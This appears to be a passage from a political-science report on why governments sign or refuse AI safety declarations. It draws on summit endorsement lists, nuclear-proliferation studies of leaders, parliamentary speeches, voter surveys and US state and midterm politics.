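The Call to Action had 57 supporters according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), an article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, and more than 60 according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. It was mild enough for almost anyone to accept. Its supporters agreed that armed forces could suffer both from adopting AI too slowly and from adopting it before testing it properly (REAIM, 2023). Even so, Israel, a close partner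 of the United States, attended the summit but did not sign, according to TechSpot.

The American declaration was more specific. According to a summary by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, its ten measures include clear uses for each military AI system, rigorous testing, and senior review of the applications with the most serious consequences. In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris called on other states to join. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) named 45 states that had joined. Potomac Officers Club, a trade site, reported a total of 47. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

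At A Coruña, in Spain, delegates from 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the outcome and the United States declined, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Other governments joined later, and by July 2026 the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45. Coincidentally, 45 states had also joined the United States in November 2023. The table compares the two lists using NATO's current membership, which includes Sweden, a member only since 2024.

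| Group | Joined the US declaration by November 2023 | Endorsed the A Coruña text by July 2026 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 31 NATO members other than the US | 29 | 24 | 23 |
| Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Other states | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 34 |

Allies dropped out less often than other states once Washington stayed away, the opposite of what would be expected if they had endorsed these texts mainly to follow Washington. Of the 32 allies that had joined the American declaration, six (19%) are missing from the Spanish list, compared with five of the 13 other states (38%). The number of allies fell from 32 to 28 while the number of other states rose, but this is weak evidence of American influence because nearly every ally had joined in 2023, so few were left to join later.

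The six missing allies are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia. The three Baltic states rely heavily on American protection against Russia, and they may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington or keep their options open for autonomous weapons. However, Finland and Norway also border Russia and belong to NATO, and both endorsed the text. Norway was not on the American list in 2023.

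The total number of endorsers fell more sharply than the number of allies among them. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 states behind the Seoul text, 16 more than the Spanish list has now. The United States accounts for one of the 16. The 35 allies in the table can account for at most seven, because 28 of them endorsed the A Coruña text. At least eight must come from a net loss among states outside these alliances. Some of these states may have cared about the American position, but alliance obligations cannot explain their absence.

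### Limits of the comparison

The comparison rules out the idea that most American allies will support a military AI declaration only if the United States does. It does not show how many of them joined the American declaration because Harris asked, or what they would have done at A Coruña if the United States had pressed them to refuse the text instead of only declining it itself.

The texts also differed. The A Coruña text recommended that governments keep audit trails, consider crisis-communication arrangements and name a national official for responsible military AI (REAIM, 2026). A government could object to one of these and still support the American measures. More than two years passed between the lists, and some governments changed in that time. Some governments may also be missing from the Spanish list because they did not attend. Kosovo, for example, joined the American declaration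 and is not on the Spanish list, but Spain does not recognise Kosovo as a state and may not have invited it.

The allies might have endorsed both texts even without the alliance, because most are wealthy democracies whose armed forces already train lawyers to review new weapons. Others may have followed a partner other than the United States. Spain belongs to the EU, and 22 of the 27 EU members endorsed its text. The three countries that have hosted these summits also endorsed it, as did Kenya, which will host the next one in April 2027. A government that has invested in a series of meetings has a reason to support what they produce. Austria, Canada and Portugal, which had agreed to chair working groups under the American declaration, endorsed the Spanish text although the United States did not.

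### Wording, timing and refusals

Critics of the diffusion explanation can accept that governments borrow from one another but argue that borrowing explains the wording and timing of commitments better than it explains refusals. The military texts support the point about wording. In The Hague, governments promised to work to keep humans responsible for decisions made with AI. The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), added that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and the A Coruña text contains a similar rule. The Seoul text also acknowledged the American declaration by name. The A Coruña text does not, but it still recommends tying each system to defined uses for which it has been tested, much as the American measures do, even though the United States, the idea's most powerful sponsor, had left by then.

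A summit's shared deadline also explains why dozens of governments commit at the same time, but not why others refuse, since they have the same deadline and have read the same draft. China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague, then declined the Seoul text 19 months later, although the Netherlands and South Korea had organised the first summit together and South Korea hosted the second. Roughly 30 governments declined with it, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others in Seoul*. China's ties to the organisers had hardly changed, but the Seoul text differed from the first. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reported that government representatives called it more "action-oriented". It also contained a clause on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the earlier text lacked.

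Defenders of diffusion reply that refusals can spread too. When a powerful state declines, its friends can more easily do the same, as may have happened with Britain in Paris. A government may also reject a text because it prefers a different institution. China had recommended working through the United Nations as early as the Hague summit, and it never joined the declaration that Washington wrote. On this account, researchers should study whom each government follows and where it prefers to negotiate, and they should expect refusals to spread through some networks as readily as signatures.

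The reply works for governments that follow others, though not consistently. Britain refused alongside the United States in Paris, then endorsed the A Coruña text a year later without it. The reply works less well for China's change between The Hague and Seoul, since China's preference for the United Nations had not stopped it from signing in The Hague. It does not explain the American refusal at A Coruña, because no stronger ally had refused first, and the United States had endorsed both earlier summit texts and written a declaration of its own. The United States had, however, changed presidents between Seoul and A Coruña.

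## The view that individual leaders decide

The change of president between Seoul and A Coruña matters only if a different president in the same position would have chosen differently. Supporters of the leader-based explanation think that leaders in the same position often would. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) urged scholars of international politics to bring the individual statesman back into their explanations.

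The United States provides an example from the early 1960s, when China was close to having nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), archival research by the political scientist Rachel Whitlark shows that John F. Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and considered a range of military options against the Chinese programme. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, was more optimistic and seems to have dropped those options before China's first test in 1964. Both men had formed their beliefs before they became president.

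A leader's past could shape policy through the leader's beliefs and tolerance of risk. A person who has gambled and won, for example, may not see the next gamble as dangerous. Experience can also teach a leader to trust allies or to rely on nobody. Leaders also choose their advisers, often from their former professional or social circles. A president who knows little about AI might hear about a dangerous model from an investor or a scientist, and the two might recommend opposite policies.

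Researchers using statistics rarely observe these processes directly. They look for patterns linking what leaders did before taking office to what their governments did afterwards. The most relevant studies concern nuclear weapons, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### Former rebels and the bomb

*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. It predicted that former rebels would seek nuclear weapons more often than other leaders. Former rebels have taken serious risks and survived. They also know how easily a government can fall, so they may value a weapon that deters invasion and doubt an ally's promise of protection. Mao Zedong, for example, feared that countries without the bomb would have to obey those that had it.

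They counted as a rebel anyone who, before taking office, had taken part in activities meant to overthrow a government. This broad definition covers Jawaharlal Nehru's nonviolent campaign against British rule in India and Charles de Gaulle's wartime leadership of the Free French. Each observation in their data is one leader in one year, because a country can have several leaders in a year. India had three in 1964, and only the last, Lal Bahadur Shastri, started a nuclear weapons programme.

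Leaders pursued the bomb in only about 3% of these leader-years. The study lists 41 leaders from 16 countries who pursued it, 29 of them former rebels. Former rebels held office in only about 36% of all leader-years.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz then controlled for conditions that could produce both rebel leaders and nuclear programmes, including a recent civil war, a leader who took power by a coup or other irregular means, and how democratic the country was. Their full model also controls for the number of neighbouring countries (a proxy for outside threats), alliances with a nuclear superpower, civilian nuclear agreements, income per person, trade, membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and how long the leader had governed without a weapons programme.

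In this logit model, former rebels were 542% more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year. Each factor in a logit model multiplies the odds of an event, and rebel experience multiplies them by about 8. A typical leader with no rebel past who has just taken office has odds of about 1 to 24 of pursuing nuclear weapons, a probability of 4%. Multiplying those odds by 8 gives 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, roughly six times as high.

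The absolute difference is usually much smaller than in this example. Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that they set the number of years without a programme to zero, which raises both probabilities. The table also includes two rows, calculated from their coefficients, for a leader who has already governed for a year or two without a programme.

| Case | Leader with no rebel past | Former rebel |
|---|---|---|
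| Observed share of leader-years with pursuit, 1980s | 2% | 8% |
| Model, typical new leader | 4% | 25% |
| Model, after one year without a programme | 0.5% | 4% |
| Model, after two years without a programme | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Model, West Germany in 1974 | 28% | 76% |
| Later version of the model, Ukraine in 1994 | 9% | 38% |

The Ukrainian figures come from Arms Control Wonk's *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015). In it, Fuhrmann and Horowitz summarise the published version of their research and estimate that former rebels are five times as likely as other leaders to pursue the bomb. The last column is hypothetical for both West Germany and Ukraine, since neither country was led by a former rebel that year. Neither government pursued the bomb, and Ukraine gave up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

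### Country or leader?

A country's circumstances could explain both why a former rebel leads it and why it seeks nuclear weapons. A state that recently fought for its independence is likely to have former rebels in government, and it may also have dangerous neighbours. Fuhrmann and Horowitz used two methods to address this problem.

The model with country fixed effects gave each country its own baseline, so it compared leaders of the same country with one another. Countries that had never pursued the bomb dropped out because their leaders did not differ in this respect, which left 621 of the 6,949 observations. The matching analysis grouped leader-years that were similar in how the leader took office, recent civil war, democracy, borders and income. It kept only the groups that contained both rebels and non-rebels, which left 4,062 observations.

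The table converts the coefficients for several of their models into odds.

| Model | Observations | Rebel past multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| No controls except time without a programme | 8,710 | 5.0 |
| All controls | 6,949 | 8.1 |
| Country fixed effects | 621 | 10.2 |
| Matched groups | 4,062 | 12.0 |
| One observation per leader | 1,175 | 4.2 |
| Only leaders who took office by regular means | 5,234 | 5.9 |

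The direction of the effect is the same in every model, but its size is uncertain. In the full model, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 3 to 23. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of the 29 former rebels who pursued the bomb, though the result is similar without those two countries.

The two methods weaken the sceptic's argument but do not refute it. Fixed effects remove only what stays the same about a country, and former rebels often govern soon after a war or an occupation, when the threat from abroad may also be greatest. Israel under David Ben-Gurion, its first prime minister, differed from Israel decades later in much more than its leader. Matching cannot balance factors the researchers did not measure, such as how strongly the governing party wanted the bomb.

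Fuhrmann and Horowitz also acknowledge that they cannot tell why a rebel past matters. The reason could be distrust of allies, tolerance of risk or something they did not consider. This makes it hard to apply the finding to a new technology, because distrust and tolerance of risk could lead to different policies.

### Identity, risk and education

Other researchers have looked for the cause in what leaders believe about their nation. *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* (Hymans, 2006) argues that no government can reliably calculate the costs and benefits of acquiring the bomb, so leaders rely on their sense of what the nation stands for and how high it ranks. Hymans classifies leaders by how they compare their nation with its most important rival. An "oppositional" leader sees the two as having nothing in common, while a "sportsmanlike" one sees them as competitors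 within a wider community. A "nationalist" believes the nation is at least the rival's equal, while a "subaltern" believes it is naturally inferior.

| Leader's conception of the nation | Emotions towards the rival | Seeks the bomb? | Resists the non-proliferation regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely |
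| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely |

In his account, fear makes the rival look more dangerous and makes a leader want to act quickly. Pride makes the leader confident that the nation can build a bomb alone and avoid accidents with it. Only the combination leads to a nuclear weapon. He thinks an oppositional nationalist coming to power is almost enough for a country to decide to build one, provided that the country has some nuclear experience and regular contact with the rival, and that the leader controls the state.

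Hymans studied Argentina, Australia, France and India in depth. By 1961 all four had the technical capacity to build a nuclear bomb, and all four faced a stronger regional power and had influential nuclear bureaucracies, but only France and India built one. In 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, named Australia among eight countries likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years unless governments agreed a global test ban. Four of the eight, including Australia, never acquired them. Capability and threat are therefore not enough to predict whether a country will build the bomb, and Hymans concludes that leaders' conceptions of the nation predict it better.

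Four cases cannot establish this as a general rule, and a historian who knows the outcome may find fear and pride in a leader's speeches more easily. The date of a decision can also be unclear. Hymans dates India's decision to 1998, though he admits that this is open to question, while Fuhrmann and Horowitz date India's pursuit of the bomb from 1964. The two accounts therefore attribute the Indian bomb to different prime ministers.

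In *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, Park (2023) studied risk tolerance among about 1,400 leaders. She could not measure it directly, so she inferred it from their backgrounds. Leaders pursued nuclear weapons more often if they had grown up poor, served in the military, had international experience, or studied a subject other than economics. She reports that the pattern remains after accounting for foreign threats and domestic politics. However, she has not always used the same traits, and her 2021 dissertation, *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, also counted age.

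Park's main example is South Korea, where Park Chung-hee, president in the 1970s, was the only South Korean leader to pursue the bomb, although North Korea threatened the country before and after his presidency and the United States withdrew troops at other times too. He had grown up in poverty and become a soldier, which fits her theory. But he had also led a military coup, so Fuhrmann and Horowitz count him as a former rebel. Because his case supports both theories, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

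*Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from Osaka University, suggests that where leaders attended university can affect which weapons they pursue. Leaders who had studied in the West were less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. However, those who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though still less likely to pursue the other two. Matsuura and colleagues think these students absorb the Western taboo against chemical and biological weapons, but also learn that nuclear weapons bring security and status.

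They left the United States, Britain and France out of the countries whose leaders they compared because, in the theory, the lesson comes from those countries. Indira Gandhi, one of their own examples, fits the theory badly. She studied at Oxford in the late 1930s, more than a decade before Britain had a bomb, so she could not have learned there what owning one was worth. India pursued nuclear weapons under her, but also under her predecessor, Shastri, who had studied in India. If the overall finding is right, though, the same education made leaders more willing to pursue one kind of weapon and less willing to pursue another, which is a reason to be wary of simple analogies.

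### Selection effects

*Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (Jervis, 2013) raises a problem that applies to all of these studies. To be certain that a leader mattered, we would need to see what someone else would have done in the same office at the same time. *How much does Trump matter?*, in The Strategist, says that if Al Gore had become US president in 2001, the country would probably have gone to war in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. Many people would find that plausible, but nobody can check it.

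Comparisons of leaders who held office are subject to a selection effect, because countries do not choose leaders at random. A party or an army that already wants the bomb may promote someone who wants it too, and that person's past will then predict the policy without having caused it. De Gaulle is a possible example. Fuhrmann and Horowitz write that he rose to power on a promise to uphold French sovereignty. France might well have built the bomb without him, because they also list six earlier French leaders who had pursued it since 1954.

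Scholars who think leaders matter have proposed two ways around the problem. One is to explain the leader's attitude instead of the state's behaviour. A president may want nuclear weapons and fail to get them because ministers, generals or legislators object, so the state's behaviour may not reflect what the president wanted. Researchers can use letters, diaries and minutes to establish whether a leader favoured nuclear weapons. Evidence from before the leader took office is especially useful because the pressures of the job cannot have shaped it. This method can show that two leaders wanted different things, but not that their countries would have acted differently.

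The other method uses changes of leader that happen for reasons unrelated to policy. Ordinary changes are misleading because conditions in the country often cause them. According to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, for example, coups are less likely when the economy is growing well, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) therefore looks at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Since the timing of such a death has little to do with the economy, a consistent change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader.

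Jones and Olken's data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries, according to the Kellogg Insight article *Do Leaders Matter?* Of these leaders, 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 died in accidents. Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed with the leader, most of all in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. They also found effects on policy, particularly monetary policy.

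The claim about autocracies is in dispute. Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' effects on growth and found that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely than leaders in democracies to have a statistically significant effect. Even if Jones and Olken are right, their method shows only that leaders matter, not which traits made the difference.

Johnson's succession comes close to this kind of test. He became president because an assassin killed Kennedy, not because voters had changed their minds about China. The two men did not face quite the same situation, however, since China's nuclear test was nearer when Johnson had to decide. AI policy has no case as useful, because no leader of the United States, China, Britain, France or India has died in office since the Bletchley summit. Researchers have only elections and party decisions to work with, and these can change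 a government's supporters and priorities along with its leader.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

The nuclear evidence makes it reasonable to expect leaders to matter for AI, but the analogy is weak in several places. Fuhrmann and Horowitz knew of no country that had made a sustained effort to build the bomb without its leader's backing, whereas companies can develop a frontier AI model without any instruction from a president. A leader's background should therefore be a weaker predictor of whether a country builds frontier AI than of whether it builds a nuclear weapon.

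Leaders have more control over safety commitments than over the technology itself, but how much depends on the form of the commitment. They can issue executive orders and reach informal understandings with one another on their own authority, but a law needs a legislature. The EU's AI Act, for example, was not the work of a single leader whose past could explain it.

Hymans argues that leaders' personal convictions matter most when a decision is rare, uncertain and taken at the very top. On smaller nuclear questions, such as whether to resist the non-proliferation regime, he thinks ordinary politics and the weighing of pros and cons often explain more. Most AI safety commitments resemble these smaller questions, since a government gives up little by signing a declaration without legal force. Under his theory, leaders' convictions would matter more in a decision to limit the military use of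 AI.

In Hymans's scheme, a sportsmanlike nationalist does not want the bomb but still resists the non-proliferation regime, because it gives some countries rights that it denies to others. A leader could similarly reject an AI agreement as unfair without wanting a dangerous system. Giving up a weapon can also be risky for a leader. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives, so other authoritarian leaders may now see a personal reason to keep their own programmes.

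It is unclear which AI policy a former rebel would prefer. If distrust of other states drives former rebels, one who led a major AI power might refuse any limit that depended on a rival's honesty. In a country without frontier AI, the same distrust might make a leader welcome strict rules for American and Chinese companies. Tolerance for risk is just as unclear a guide to policy, since a cautious leader might fear either an accident or falling behind.

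The traits from the nuclear studies also do little to distinguish the leaders who have made the main decisions on AI. No American president or British prime minister since the Bletchley summit had been a rebel before first taking office, and neither had Xi or Emmanuel Macron, the French president. Rebel experience therefore cannot explain why Trump revoked Biden's order on safety tests. Park's indicators do differ between the two presidents, but they don't help explain the decision either, because Trump has a degree in economics, came from a rich family and did not serve in the military, traits she associates with less risk-taking.

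No study seems to test whether leaders' backgrounds predict AI safety commitments. Park comes closest. She recommends that American intelligence agencies use profiles of foreign leaders to anticipate policy on AI and autonomous weapons, but she tests her index only on nuclear programmes. A statistical test would have little data at present, because governments have been making commitments at AI summits only since 2023, whereas Fuhrmann and Horowitz had 55 years of data. A background trait also cannot explain much about a text that nearly everyone signs, such as the New Delhi declaration.

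## The view that parties, voters and industry decide

Leaders rarely make AI policy alone. They need votes or allies to take office, money to campaign, and usually a legislature to pass laws. On the domestic view, a government's AI safety commitments depend on what these supporters want and on who can block a decision. Two leaders with the same beliefs could choose differently because they rely on different people, and a leader could change policy without changing their beliefs.

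A government has a reason to promise safeguards if it expects voters to punish it for an AI accident or for lost jobs. But voters will do that only if they care enough about AI for it to affect their vote, and most weigh several issues at once. So a majority can want stricter rules for years without any party losing a seat over the issue.

An AI developer pays for the tests that a law requires, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster is spread across the whole population. The developer therefore has more reason to hire lobbyists than any one voter has to write to a legislator. It also knows more about its models than the officials who regulate them do. However, companies disagree about regulation, and some fund campaigns for stricter rules.

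In political science, a "veto player" is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. An American federal law needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and normally the president, and most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. The need for all this consent favors existing policy, so a strict AI law is hard to pass and, once passed, hard to repeal.

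A party's position may also depend on whether it is in power. A governing party is responsible for growth, investment and public services, all of which AI might help with, while an opposition party can talk about the workers who may lose their jobs.

### Parties in government and opposition

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, compared governing and opposition parties using 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI terms in many languages, which produced 19,411 possible matches, and then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that dealt with AI and work. They also used the model to label whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. They did not give the model the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded,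 the model's relevance labels matched the person's 97.8% of the time.

Of the proposals in these speeches, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% were about regulation and restriction, 20.6% were about training and 2.3% were about compensation for workers. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and favour adoption, and less likely to stress threats and favour regulation. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for country, year and party family (such as conservative or green).

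A party's ideological family mattered more than whether it was in government. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to workers, compared with about a third from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but their proposals leaned towards adopting AI.

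These results don't prove that taking office changes a party's position, because Chueri and Törnberg compared different parties of the same family, not the same party before and after an election. Voters may prefer parties that were already keen on AI. The British Labour Party is one case that allows a before-and-after comparison. In opposition, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. Seven months after it won the election, in February 2025, its government declined to sign the Paris statement and had still not introduced a bill.

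If office does have this effect, it is harder to tell how much individual leaders matter. A new prime minister often brings a party from opposition into government, so a change that seems to come from the new leader may be one that any leader of that party would have made on taking power.

The speeches are also only loosely related to AI safety commitments. The largest topic among the calls for regulation, at 36.1%, was protecting copyright, creative work and the media. A legislator who worries about illustrators' incomes may have no opinion on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

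### What the public wants

Voters seem to want more caution than most parties offer. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The random variation let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

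Respondents chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features, and it was similar whether the proposal concerned AI in the workplace, in policing or in war.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to be statistically significant. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

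The British answers are hard to square with an explanation based on voters. British respondents were among the most supportive of safety and also wanted international rules, yet their government had refused to sign in Paris ten months earlier. The American refusal fits the survey better, since a president would lose little by rejecting an international text that voters did not strongly want. But Americans also put safety ahead of innovation, while the Trump administration has put innovation first.

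Governments can ignore such preferences partly because a respondent who chooses safety in a questionnaire may still vote on taxes. The survey didn't measure how much people care about their preferences. Respondents also gave even the less popular options an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that they would accept many kinds of regulation and gives governments a lot of freedom.

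Well-off people may also have more influence than others. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. Left-right ideology made no difference to preferences in the survey, but it strongly divided parties in the parliamentary speeches. If both findings are right, parties do more than pass on their voters' views.

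### Which American states introduce AI bills

Comparing American states holds the country's position in the world constant. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills. They used qualitative comparative analysis, as Sun and Chen did for eight countries. The conditions they tested were the age of a state's population, its income per person, its success in reducing poverty, the governor's party and the party its voters lean towards.

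Denford and colleagues found two combinations of state characteristics associated with many AI bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations. Few bills came from states with Republican-leaning voters, states with older and poorer populations, or states with older populations and Republican governors. Some of the older and poorer states, such as Hawaii and Maine, lean Democratic, so party alone does not explain the pattern. The researchers conclude that some states lack the will to regulate AI and others lack the money and staff.

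Two combinations went with many bills to set up oversight of AI, the kind of bill closest to safety commitments: high income with a high poverty rate, and high income with a Democratic governor. This result needs some caution because the study lists Virginia as having a Democratic governor here but a Republican one in its results on transparency bills.

A larger limitation is that the study counts the bills legislators introduced, not the ones that became law. One legislator can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. The count also includes bills that few people would call AI safety commitments, such as those on deepfakes.

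Republican politicians do not always oppose state regulation. In July 2025 the Republican-majority US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Denford and colleagues cite this vote as a sign that the dispute over the states' role is unresolved. A Republican senator can dislike AI regulation and still want their state to be free to decide.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

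In the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, two networks of political groups spent heavily on opposite sides of AI regulation. Both relied on super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate their spending with candidates. The table uses figures NDTV Profit published shortly after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
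| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called | 10 (59%) |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. Amodei personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

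Leading the Future appears to have done better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money changes nothing. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a WIRED report that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost.

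Both networks largely stayed out of the close races in November. Sledge calculated from official records that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. About 42% of the primary money, $21.3 million, went into one Democratic primary in New York. That spending targeted Alex Bores, who wrote the state's frontier AI law and lost the primary.

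Leading the Future put $8 million into defeating Bores, and other legislators may have concluded that writing such a law is dangerous. But the victory also hurt the network. NDTV Profit reported that the victory mobilised supporters of AI safety and that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees. A win rate would not measure either effect.

A winning candidate does not necessarily adopt the donor's policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. To measure Leading the Future's influence, researchers would need to compare the votes on AI bills of politicians it supported with those of similar politicians it did not support.

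### Data centres and AI safety

AI was an issue in the campaign mainly because of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Three-quarters opposed a new data centre in their community. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

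People can oppose data centres without wanting safety tests for frontier AI. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe their August poll of 1,000 adults, in which they asked opponents of data centres to give reasons in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI and its industry. A government could satisfy most of these opponents by moving a data centre or protecting them from higher bills, without testing AI models.

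The same poll found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained when the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This does not prove that the issue moved votes, because people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidates' view of data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

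Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, is a clearer example of public pressure. In 2025 he said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The policy changed even though the governor and the party in power had not. Public Citizen, a campaign group, then found that the state had not fully implemented the policy and was still issuing some permits. Abbott lost the election despite the change in policy.

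Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reports that they took at least seven Republican seats in the Senate, giving them at least 54. With 54, they would still need six Republicans to reach 60 votes and 13 to reach the two-thirds majority that could override a presidential veto. NBC News projected at least 255 Democratic seats in the House, where an override would take about 35 Republicans if every member voted.

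These obstacles also protect the states' AI laws, because the single set of federal rules that Leading the Future wants in their place would also need an act of Congress. The election therefore made a federal ban on state regulation less likely without making a strict federal law easy to pass.

### One governor and three California bills

California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in 2025 and SB 813 in 2026. Democrats controlled the legislature throughout. Because the governor did not change, a leader effect in the usual sense cannot explain the different outcomes.

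The bills themselves differed. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. SB 53 required less of developers, leaving out SB 1047's kill switch and compulsory outside audits. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and revised SB 53 after an expert group Newsom had convened recommended more transparency.

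Industry's position changed too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. But companies had less to object to in the second bill, so their softer position may have resulted from its content and not been a separate reason it was signed. Industry may also have shaped that content, since Wiener had good reason to leave out the provisions companies had opposed most strongly.

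Public pressure is a weaker explanation for SB 53. Supporters of SB 1047 could already point to favourable polls in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. It may have mattered more that Trump had revoked Biden's order by the time SB 53 reached Newsom, so California could no longer leave safety reporting to the federal government.

SB 813 came during the 2026 backlash against the industry, which makes public pressure a more plausible explanation. But the bill, as state senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, also offered AI developers some protection from lawsuits if private bodies approved by the state certified them. A governor could sign such a bill to please worried voters, companies, or both.

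The change in content is the best-documented explanation for SB 53. A firmer test would require Newsom to decide on nearly the same bill twice under different public pressure, which did not happen with these three bills. The veto did not hurt Wiener's career. He won a US House seat in November 2026 with help from Public First.

### Dictators and ministries

Dictators face no competitive elections, but many of them still depend on a party, an army or a bureaucracy. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) studied how much this dependence affects whether dictators pursue nuclear weapons, so their evidence applies to AI by analogy. Earlier researchers had compared democracies with dictatorships and found little difference in how often they sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks thought this comparison hid a difference among dictatorships.

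They separated out personalist regimes, in which one person dominates the state and neither the party nor the army has much independent power. They identified these regimes by asking, for example, whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on the leader's favour. By this measure China was personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin, who led it in the 1990s.

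Way and Weeks compared regimes between 1946 and 2009 using two lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years in power, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. In models that left out the smallest economies, the odds of pursuit were five to six times as high for personalist regimes as for others.

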